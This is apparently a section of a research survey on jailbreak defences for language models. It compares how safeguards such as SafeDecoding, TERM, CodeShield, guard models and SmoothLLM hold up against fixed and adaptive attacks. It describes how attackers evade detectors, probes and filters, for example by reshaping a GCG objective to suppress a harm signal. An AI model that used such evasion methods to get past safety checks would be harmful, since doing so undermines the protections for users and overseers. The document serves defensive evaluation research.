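Mia and colleagues tested SafeDecoding in 2026 against nine attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, but did not describe any of them as tailored to SafeDecoding. They also tested SafeProbing, a later defence that monitors whether the model detects harm while it generates the answer.

| Attack | No defence | SafeDecoding | SafeProbing |
|---|---|---|---|
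| AutoDAN | 76% | 28% | 12% |
| CodeChameleon | 62% | 40% | 4% |
| DeepInception | 42% | 44% | 2% |
| TAP | 40% | 24% | 18% |
| Cipher | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 22% | 16% | 8% |
| Jailbroken | 22% | 6% | 2% |
| In-context attack | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 34.00% | 17.56% | 5.11% |

SafeDecoding halved the average attack success rate, but it no longer stood out from the other early defences, since Self-reminder had reached 6.44%. SafeDecoding had no effect against DeepInception, although it had stopped that attack completely on Vicuna. One difference is that GPT-5-mini judged the whole answer in the newer test, so an answer that refused and then complied would count as a successful attack. The token probabilities of Llama-3.1 and its expert may also have been more similar under the fictional framing than those of Vicuna and its expert.

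SafeDecoding lowered Llama-3.1's refusal rate on harmless requests from 8.0% to 6.4%, but raised Qwen3.5-4B's from 2.4% to 15.6%. Qwen3.5-4B's average usefulness score also fell from 76.4% to 57.1%. The defence did not help either model with plain harmful requests.

Qwen wrote an average of 1,020 tokens of reasoning per request without a defence, but only 11 with SafeDecoding. Its average response time fell from 72 to 32 seconds, which made SafeDecoding look very efficient. Mia and colleagues do not explain the drop in reasoning. A likely reason is that a reasoning model's first tokens normally begin its reasoning, not its answer, so an expert trained on short, direct refusals could push the model into answering at once. Skipping the reasoning would probably make its answers worse.

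If this is what happened, controlling the first two tokens no longer controls the start of the answer. A developer could apply the rule after the reasoning instead, but by then the reasoning may already have led the model towards complying. Yang and colleagues found that a single safety-related word at the start of the reasoning reduced harmful answers, which suggests that an intervention at the beginning can still work if it starts the right kind of reasoning rather than replacing it.

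### Defences that act throughout the answer

Several later methods extend SafeDecoding beyond the first tokens or change the source of its safety signal. Mia and colleagues describe SecDecoding, which gets its safety signal by contrasting models, and SSD, which builds safety into speculative decoding, where a small model drafts tokens for a larger one. AED has the model evaluate its own output repeatedly as it writes. All these methods can be harder to deploy than a new prompt because they need access to the model's internal values, a compatible second model or extra computation.

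SafeProbing's results show that continued monitoring can help. It did better than SafeDecoding against all six attacks that at least one of the two defences did not fully stop. The two methods also detect harm in different ways, so the improvement may not come from continued monitoring alone. SafeProbing roughly doubled the response time on Qwen3.5-4B, from 72 to 141 seconds, but added only about two seconds on Llama-3.1.

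Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, go further and adjust the model's internal calculations at every token, without a safety-tuned copy. Their method uses attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. For attention weights a₁ to aₙ, it calculates the normalised entropy

H = −(1/log n) Σᵢ aᵢ log aᵢ,

which is 0 if all the attention is on one token and 1 if it is spread evenly over all n. TERM averages this value over the last part of the prompt to get a baseline for that prompt. As the model writes, TERM keeps measuring the entropy at one chosen layer and checks how far it has risen above the baseline.

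A large or lasting rise increases a control signal C, which stays between 0 and 1. TERM then multiplies that layer's contribution to the most recent tokens by

ω = 1 − βC,

with a lower limit of −1, where β sets the strength of the intervention. A weak signal leaves the layer almost unchanged, while a strong one cancels or even reverses its contribution.

Dang and colleagues tested TERM against seven attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN and Cipher. The table gives the average attack success rate, calculated from their defence success rates, and the average share of harmless requests refused on two benchmarks.

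| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, TERM | Harmless refused, no defence | Harmless refused, TERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 3.0% | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.6% | 1.6% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.7% | 10.7% | 13.7% | 6.8% |

The defence made all three models safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests. On Llama-3.1, it kept 94% of the original generation speed. The benefit varied widely on other models. Attack success fell from 55% to 13% on Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 33% to 32% on Qwen3-8B.

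The low refusal rates depend on two parts of the method. Without the comparison with the prompt's baseline, Llama-3.1 refused 78% of harmless requests, and without the accumulation over successive tokens it refused 83%. TERM therefore needs the baseline to avoid refusing harmless requests, but it measures that baseline on text that the attacker writes. A search run with the defence active might find prompts that keep the entropy close to the baseline while producing a harmful answer. Dang and colleagues report no adaptive test and name adaptive and multi-turn attacks as future work.

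Mia and colleagues' results for SafeProbing have the same limitation, since none of their nine attacks was tailored to it. A full search against each new defence takes a lot of work, but testing can start by selecting attacks from a fixed collection with the defence in mind. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compares this with ordinary selection from the same collection, so any difference comes from how the attacks were selected. It finds that an attack's strength depends on the defence, the collection and the evaluation budget. The inequality shows why selection could matter for SafeDecoding, since the prompt that makes the original model most likely to comply need not be the one that makes the combined scores favour compliance.

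## Why a fixed defence gives way, premise by premise

The case for expecting a static defence to fail against an adaptive attacker has four premises:

1. The defence stays the same while the attacker learns how to get past it.
2. The attacker receives feedback that helps them improve.
3. Some prompts get past the defence and still produce a harmful answer.
4. The attacker can afford to search until they find such a prompt.

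If all four premises are true, the attack eventually succeeds. A defender therefore needs to make only one false, and researchers have tried this with each.

### Defences that keep learning

A defence that updates would deny the attacker a fixed target. Le, Gondi and colleagues built one for agents (*Self-Evolving Defense*, September 2026). After each task, a judge model reads everything the agent did. If the agent caused harm, the system saves a record of the failure and writes a rule stating what to look for next time and how to respond. It groups related rules under more general ones. Before a new task, it adds up to three relevant rules and the general rules above them to the system prompt, leaving the agent's weights unchanged.

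The researchers tested the system against two attacks, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, using requests from HarmBench. Both attacks revise their prompts based on the defended agent's answers. The table compares the updating system with two static jailbreak defences. Llama Guard 3 is a safety classifier, and SafeHarbor looks up safety rules in a stored collection.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | SafeHarbor | Self-Evolving Defense |
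|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 97.9% | 93.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 39.9% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM 5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 29.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM 5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 14.9% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 15.6% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

Llama Guard 3 barely changed AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate on DeepSeek V4 Flash, although it had reduced the success rate of a set of ready-made attack prompts on the same model from 25.6% to 8.2%. The updating system had the lowest attack success rate in every row, but on Kimi K3 it beat SafeHarbor by only two to three points.

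Updating explains only part of this advantage. In a separate run with X-Teaming on GLM 5.2, Le and colleagues stopped the system from writing new rules after the first 100 requests. The attack succeeded on 23.4% of requests without a defence, 13.4% with the frozen rules and 9.4% with continued updating. The frozen rules accounted for ten of the fourteen percentage points of improvement, so a static defence can hold up fairly well against an adaptive attack if its developer built it from that attack's earlier successes. The researchers acknowledge, however, that their system may do less well against attacks unlike the failures it has already recorded.

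The system also learns only from attacks that succeed and that the judge notices, so the first attacker to use a new method gets through. Its learning procedure is also fixed, so an informed attacker could try to exploit it, for example by making the system write bad rules. Some bad rules appeared without any such attempt. The judge marked a few legitimate tasks as harmful because one of their steps looked suspicious, and the resulting rules blocked similar tasks. On one benchmark of harmless agent tasks, the score fell from 66.9% with no rules to 64.7% with frozen rules and 63.1% with continued updating.

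### Withholding feedback

A company that hosts its own model can keep the defence secret, hide output probabilities, limit queries and close suspicious accounts. A developer who releases the weights can do none of this. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, point out that developers cannot control how other people run a downloaded model. Someone with the weights can leave out any of the five defences from 2023 and early 2024 (the reminder, the refusal examples, the retokenizer, the expert model and the final check), so they don't need to defeat them.

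Keeping a defence secret helps somewhat when the model is hosted. The search by Nasr and colleagues did better against MELON when given a description of how the defence worked, but it usually succeeded without one. It is also hard for a company to hide its use of a published method, because an attacker can guess that the company uses it and prepare accordingly.

Hiding the output probabilities blocks the demonstration search of Zheng and colleagues in its original form, but it doesn't block attacks that work from text. Both attacks in the experiment by Le and colleagues needed only the agent's responses. An attacker can also do most of the search on an open model and finish it on the hosted one. Hiding probabilities probably matters most when a model gives nearly the same refusal every time, because an attacker then can learn little from the text about which prompt came closest to working.

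Account closures could make a larger difference. Suppose the company closes an account after ten failed attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the repeated-attempt formula gives one account a 40% chance of succeeding before closure, so an attacker needs two or three accounts on average. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance, they need about 100. Closing accounts is therefore a serious obstacle only to attacks that rarely succeed. It also makes a static defence more valuable, because lowering the chance of success per attempt now forces the attacker to get more accounts as well as make more attempts.

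However, the company cannot set the limit very low, because a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages will flag about ten from someone who sends a thousand. The company would have to consider how often an account triggers the detector, or have people review the flagged messages. None of the experiments on these defences included closing an attacker's account, so they don't measure how much protection this would add in practice.

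### Signals that the attacker can avoid

Most safeguards react to something that tends to accompany an attack, such as strange text, so an attacker who finds a prompt without that feature can still get the model to write the harmful answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how often three safeguards blocked the same 100 harmful requests in different forms. The first, a likelihood filter, flags passages to which the model assigns low probability. The second, a probe, is a small classifier that reads the model's internal values at a middle layer. The third, a guard model, is a separate language model trained to classify text by its meaning.

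| Safeguard on Vicuna-7B | Plain requests blocked | Requests with a fixed suffix blocked | Searched prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Probe | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Guard model | 98% | 98% | 96% |

The filter stopped every prompt with a meaningless suffix but none of the fluent prompts that the search produced. Before the search, the probe scored a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one about 93% of the time, but the search moved the scores of harmful prompts into the range typical of harmless ones. The guard model was much harder to evade, presumably because its output depended more closely on the harmful request itself.

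Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, found the same weakness in a detector that blocks a prompt only if two internal signals, one for harmful content and one for a jailbreak, are both high. The detector's developers had reported a 0% success rate for GCG in some settings. Derya and Sunar changed GCG's objective so that the search also lowered the harmful-content signal. The attack's success rate then averaged 46.2% across five configurations on Llama-3-8B, even though the jailbreak signal stayed high. Recalibrating the detector did not solve the problem.

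They then designed a replacement, RTV, around something the attack needs. Earlier research had found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal values, and that GCG suffixes work by suppressing it. RTV measures how closely a prompt's internal values align with this direction at several layers and token positions, giving a profile of 15 numbers. It uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how unusual the profile is:

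D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where x is the profile, μ is the average profile of a reference group and Σ describes how the numbers normally vary together. The attacker has to suppress the refusal signal to make the model comply, but doing so tends to make the profile unusual.

The best attack that Derya and Sunar could devise with full knowledge of RTV succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. They also designed the defence, and tests by a defence's own designers have often been too weak. Still, this is better evidence than a test with fixed prompts, and it suggests that a static defence is harder to evade when it reacts to the mechanism of an attack rather than just to a common side effect.

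### Training that changes the model

A developer could also try to remove the harmful behaviour itself. In June 2026, Zhang, Lu and Li proposed CodeShield, a training method for attacks that restrict the form of the model's output so that it cannot give an ordinary refusal. CodeShield uses direct preference optimization to teach the model to refuse if it can, and otherwise to write harmless code unrelated to the request rather than harmful code. The training pairs each harmful request with five varied pieces of harmless code, so that an attacker cannot rule out the safe response by excluding a single pattern.

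The researchers first used a fixed output restriction. They then tested an adaptive attacker, a second language model that read each response and revised the restriction for up to ten rounds. RMCBench and MalwareBench are collections of requests for malicious code.

| Model | Requests | Fixed attack, original model | Fixed attack, CodeShield | Adaptive attack, CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | RMCBench | 82.8% | 7.7% | 6.0% |
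| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | MalwareBench | 83.4% | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RMCBench | 85.5% | 7.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MalwareBench | 83.0% | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | RMCBench | 63.4% | 6.0% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | MalwareBench | 70.1% | 9.7% | 8.8% |

Adapting the attacks changed their success rate by between −1.7 and +5.3 percentage points. The largest increase, from 3.3% to 8.6%, more than doubled the rate, but every rate stayed far below the original model's. CodeShield's weights do not change after deployment, so it is also a static defence, and these results are evidence against the claim that a fixed defence must collapse as soon as an attacker adapts.

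The result depended heavily on the training examples. When Zhang, Lu and Li trained the same models to prefer ordinary refusals over harmful code, the fixed attack still succeeded on average between 46% and 77% of the time, depending on the model. Those models had learned to respond safely by refusing, but the attacker could prevent them from giving a refusal.

With CodeShield, the models could still write code. Qwen2.5-Coder solved 66.9% of ordinary programming tasks at the first attempt, down from 68.6%, and Llama-3 solved 46.9%, down from 53.7%, while Qwen2.5 improved slightly. The models could presumably still write malicious programs but had become much less likely to do so. Some harmful answers remained possible, as the third premise requires, but this attacker rarely obtained one.

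The test probably makes the defence look stronger than it is. It counted only the answer from the last round, so an attacker who succeeded in round four but failed in round ten counted as unsuccessful. The attacker also revised only the output restriction, not the request. Searching over both might have broken the defence more often.

### Combining several safeguards

Companies often place several safeguards around a model in the hope that one will catch what another misses. How well this works depends on whether they fail on the same prompts. If two safeguards let through shares p₁ and p₂ of a set of prompts, the share that passes both is

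p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Suppose each lets through 10%. With no correlation, only 1% of prompts pass both. With a correlation of 0.6, the share is 6.4%, so the second safeguard adds much less than its own success rate suggests.

In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this with seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B. They ran a separate search against each safeguard and recorded which requests each search broke. For the 15 pairs of safeguards that excluded the guard model, the correlation between these records ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. But two searches on the undefended model also had a correlation of 0.62, so much of the overlap seems to come from some requests being easier to break than others, whatever the safeguard. These correlations compare requests, not identical prompts, so they should not be used in the formula above.

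The researchers therefore also attacked the complete system. With all seven safeguards active, the search succeeded on 2.3% of requests, compared with 3.0% for the guard model alone. That difference is too small to show that the other six helped. Without the guard model, those six let through 57.3% of requests, more than the 47.3% on which all six had failed when tested separately. The best of the six had let through 64.7% on its own, so combining them lowered the rate by about seven percentage points.

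The combination also refused most harmless requests. Vicuna refused 8 of 100 without any safeguard and 83 with all seven. Twenty-three of those 83 had passed every safeguard when the researchers tested each safeguard separately. Some safeguards change the prompt or the instructions, and together they caused refusals that none of them caused alone. On a second set of 400 harmless requests, the combined system answered two.

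Adding a safeguard can still help if it catches harmful answers that the existing ones miss. But the number of layers is a poor measure of protection. Here the guard model provided nearly all of the protection, and even it did worse when a language model rewrote its own attack prompts.

### Making the search more expensive

A defence that doesn't stop every attack can still be useful if it makes success take too much effort. The static defences in Le and colleagues' experiment hardly did this. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98 of 100 requests against undefended DeepSeek V4 Flash, with a median of three rounds per success. It succeeded on all 100 with Llama Guard 3 and 93 with SafeHarbor, and the median rose only to four. With the updating defence, it succeeded on 10, with a median of 11.5 rounds.

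Randomness could raise the cost by making the outcome of each attempt less predictable. SmoothLLM applies random character changes to several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. If each copy independently produces a harmful answer with probability s, and the system follows the majority of n copies, where n is odd, the attack succeeds with probability

Σₖ C(n, k) sᵏ(1 − s)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2. With five copies, a fragile prompt that survives 30% of the random changes succeeds 16% of the time. A sturdy prompt that survives 90% of them succeeds 99% of the time. Voting protects well against prompts that break easily, but it actually helps a prompt that usually survives.

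Small changes tend to disrupt an optimised suffix. An adaptive attacker can look for prompts that still work after such changes by testing each candidate on several altered copies. Zheng and colleagues adapted their demonstration search to SmoothLLM in this way. They tried three kinds of random change and altered between 5% and 20% of the prompt. Larger changes reduced the attack's success rate, especially when it used few examples. But with eight examples chosen by the search, the success rate on Llama-2 stayed at about 80% or higher for all three kinds of change.

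Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a similar voting defence. On Vicuna, it reduced the success rate of a fixed suffix from 32% to 5%, but the success rate of prompts found by search only from 74% to 65%. The smaller reduction is unlikely to be due to chance, since 43 of 300 paired attempts succeeded only without the defence and 15 only with it. The defence also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 8% to 20%.

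Choosing α at random in SafeDecoding, as Xu and colleagues suggested, would stop an attacker from tuning a prompt to one exact value. But in the earlier example, SafeDecoding refuses only if α is above 3.5, so a fixed α of 4 would refuse every time. If the system instead drew α evenly from the range 2 to 5 for each answer, the prompt would work half the time, and the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be about 97%.

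Randomising α protects about as well as fixing it at the weakest value in its range if an attacker can keep trying. It adds no protection against a prompt that works at every value in the range.

Randomness is more useful when the attacker gets only one or two attempts. If a company has two rules and every jailbreak beats exactly one of them, an attacker who knows which rule is in use always succeeds. Choosing a rule at random for each attempt cuts the success rate to 50%, but over ten attempts the chance of at least one success is back up to 99.9%. Randomisation therefore works best alongside limits on repeated queries, and the experiments with static defences rarely test the two together.

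### Attackers who do not adapt

Many people who try to jailbreak a chatbot probably copy a prompt from somewhere and give up if it fails. A developer mainly worried about them has good reason to care about fixed attacks. In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) tested a new static defence in September against 22 types of fixed attack on 33 open models. The defence inserts punctuation into the prompt at positions chosen by an evolutionary search. A judge scored each answer from 0 for a complete refusal to 10 for full compliance.

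The defence lowered the most common score from 10 to 2, while the average quality of answers to harmless questions fell only from 8.62 to 8.35. Some highly harmful answers still got through. Reš and colleagues say they did not test adaptive attackers and do not claim that the defence is robust against someone who knows the rule. Such an attacker could apply the same punctuation to candidate prompts on their own computer, because the rule always makes the same changes.

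People who only copy prompts can also benefit from those who adapt them. Once one person finds and shares a prompt that beats a widely used defence, anyone can use it, even without knowing that the defence exists. Prompts that fail are less likely to spread, so a collection made before the defence appeared will gradually become a poorer guide to what users try. Fixed tests remain useful, but developers need to refresh them.

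### Old models and failed attacks

The pattern also appears in newer models, although the best-documented tests of the five defences used small, old ones. Llama Guard 3 never reduced AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate by more than three percentage points on any of the three 2026 models that Le and colleagues tested. The choice of model made a far larger difference. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 98% of requests to DeepSeek V4 Flash and 19% of those to Kimi K3. Better safety in the model itself may therefore matter more than adding an old defence around it.

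Static defences also did better in some of these newer tests. SafeHarbor halved the success rate of X-Teaming, an adaptive attack, on Kimi K3 from 28.1% to 13.9%, though about one attempt in seven still succeeded.

Adapting an attack can also make it less effective. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies a defence for models that accept images. The model checks its own answer and, if it finds harm, answers again from a written description of the image. The researchers found that attaching an unrelated image to an encoded text request made this defence much more effective. They then tried two adaptive methods on GPT-4o mini, one aimed at the image description and one that asked for a different style of answer.

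| Condition, 50 requests | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 78% |
| Defence, original attack | 6% |
| Defence, adapted image | 24% |
| Defence, adapted wording | 8% |
| Defence, both adaptations | 2% |

The adapted image quadrupled the success rate to 24%, but adding the second method reduced the number of successful requests to one. The combined wording was so forceful that the model refused 46 of the 50 prompts. Zhang, Guan and colleagues read the 12 successful answers to the adapted image and found that most were unfinished code rather than working harmful programs, so 24% may be too high.

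This result shows that knowing about a defence doesn't guarantee a better attack. It is much weaker evidence of how the defence would fare against a persistent attacker, who would see the combination fail and return to the method that had worked. The researchers tested only two ideas on one model with 50 requests, and they do not present it as evidence of robustness.

### What follows from a fixed-attack score

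The relationship between fixed and adaptive results does not depend on any of these particular experiments. Let sᵢ(x) be the probability that prompt x obtains a harmful answer to request i from the defended system. A fixed attack with one prepared prompt fᵢ for each of n requests has the expected success rate

F = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(fᵢ).

Now let Rᵢ be the set of prompts that an adaptive attacker could find within their budget. The best result available to that attacker is

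A = (1/n) Σᵢ max sᵢ(x),

where the maximum is over all x in Rᵢ. If the attacker can also use the prepared prompts, each fᵢ belongs to Rᵢ and A must be at least as large as F. The fixed result is therefore a floor for the best adaptive attack. It sets no ceiling, because it contains no information about the prompts that nobody tried. A success rate of 0% against fixed attacks is compatible with any value of A from 0% to 100%.

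A particular adaptive attack can still score below F, as the combined method on GPT-4o mini did, because A describes the best prompt within reach, which researchers may not find. The 7% success rate against RTV and the 4% to 13% against CodeShield are therefore also lower bounds that a better search could raise. They are still more informative than results from fixed attacks because someone looked for weaknesses.

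A ceiling requires a reason why no prompt in Rᵢ can succeed. Derya and Sunar describe erase-and-check, which offers a guarantee of this kind by testing a prompt with parts removed. Attackers can avoid it by writing a fluent jailbreak instead of adding a string, so the guarantee covers only some of the prompts they could use.

The four premises give good reason to expect an adaptive attacker to do better than a fixed one, but how much better depends on the defence. A static safeguard may leave A almost unchanged, as Llama Guard 3 did on DeepSeek V4 Flash, or reduce it substantially, as CodeShield appears to do. A low score against fixed attacks therefore does not show that a defence is robust, though some fixed defences may still be useful.
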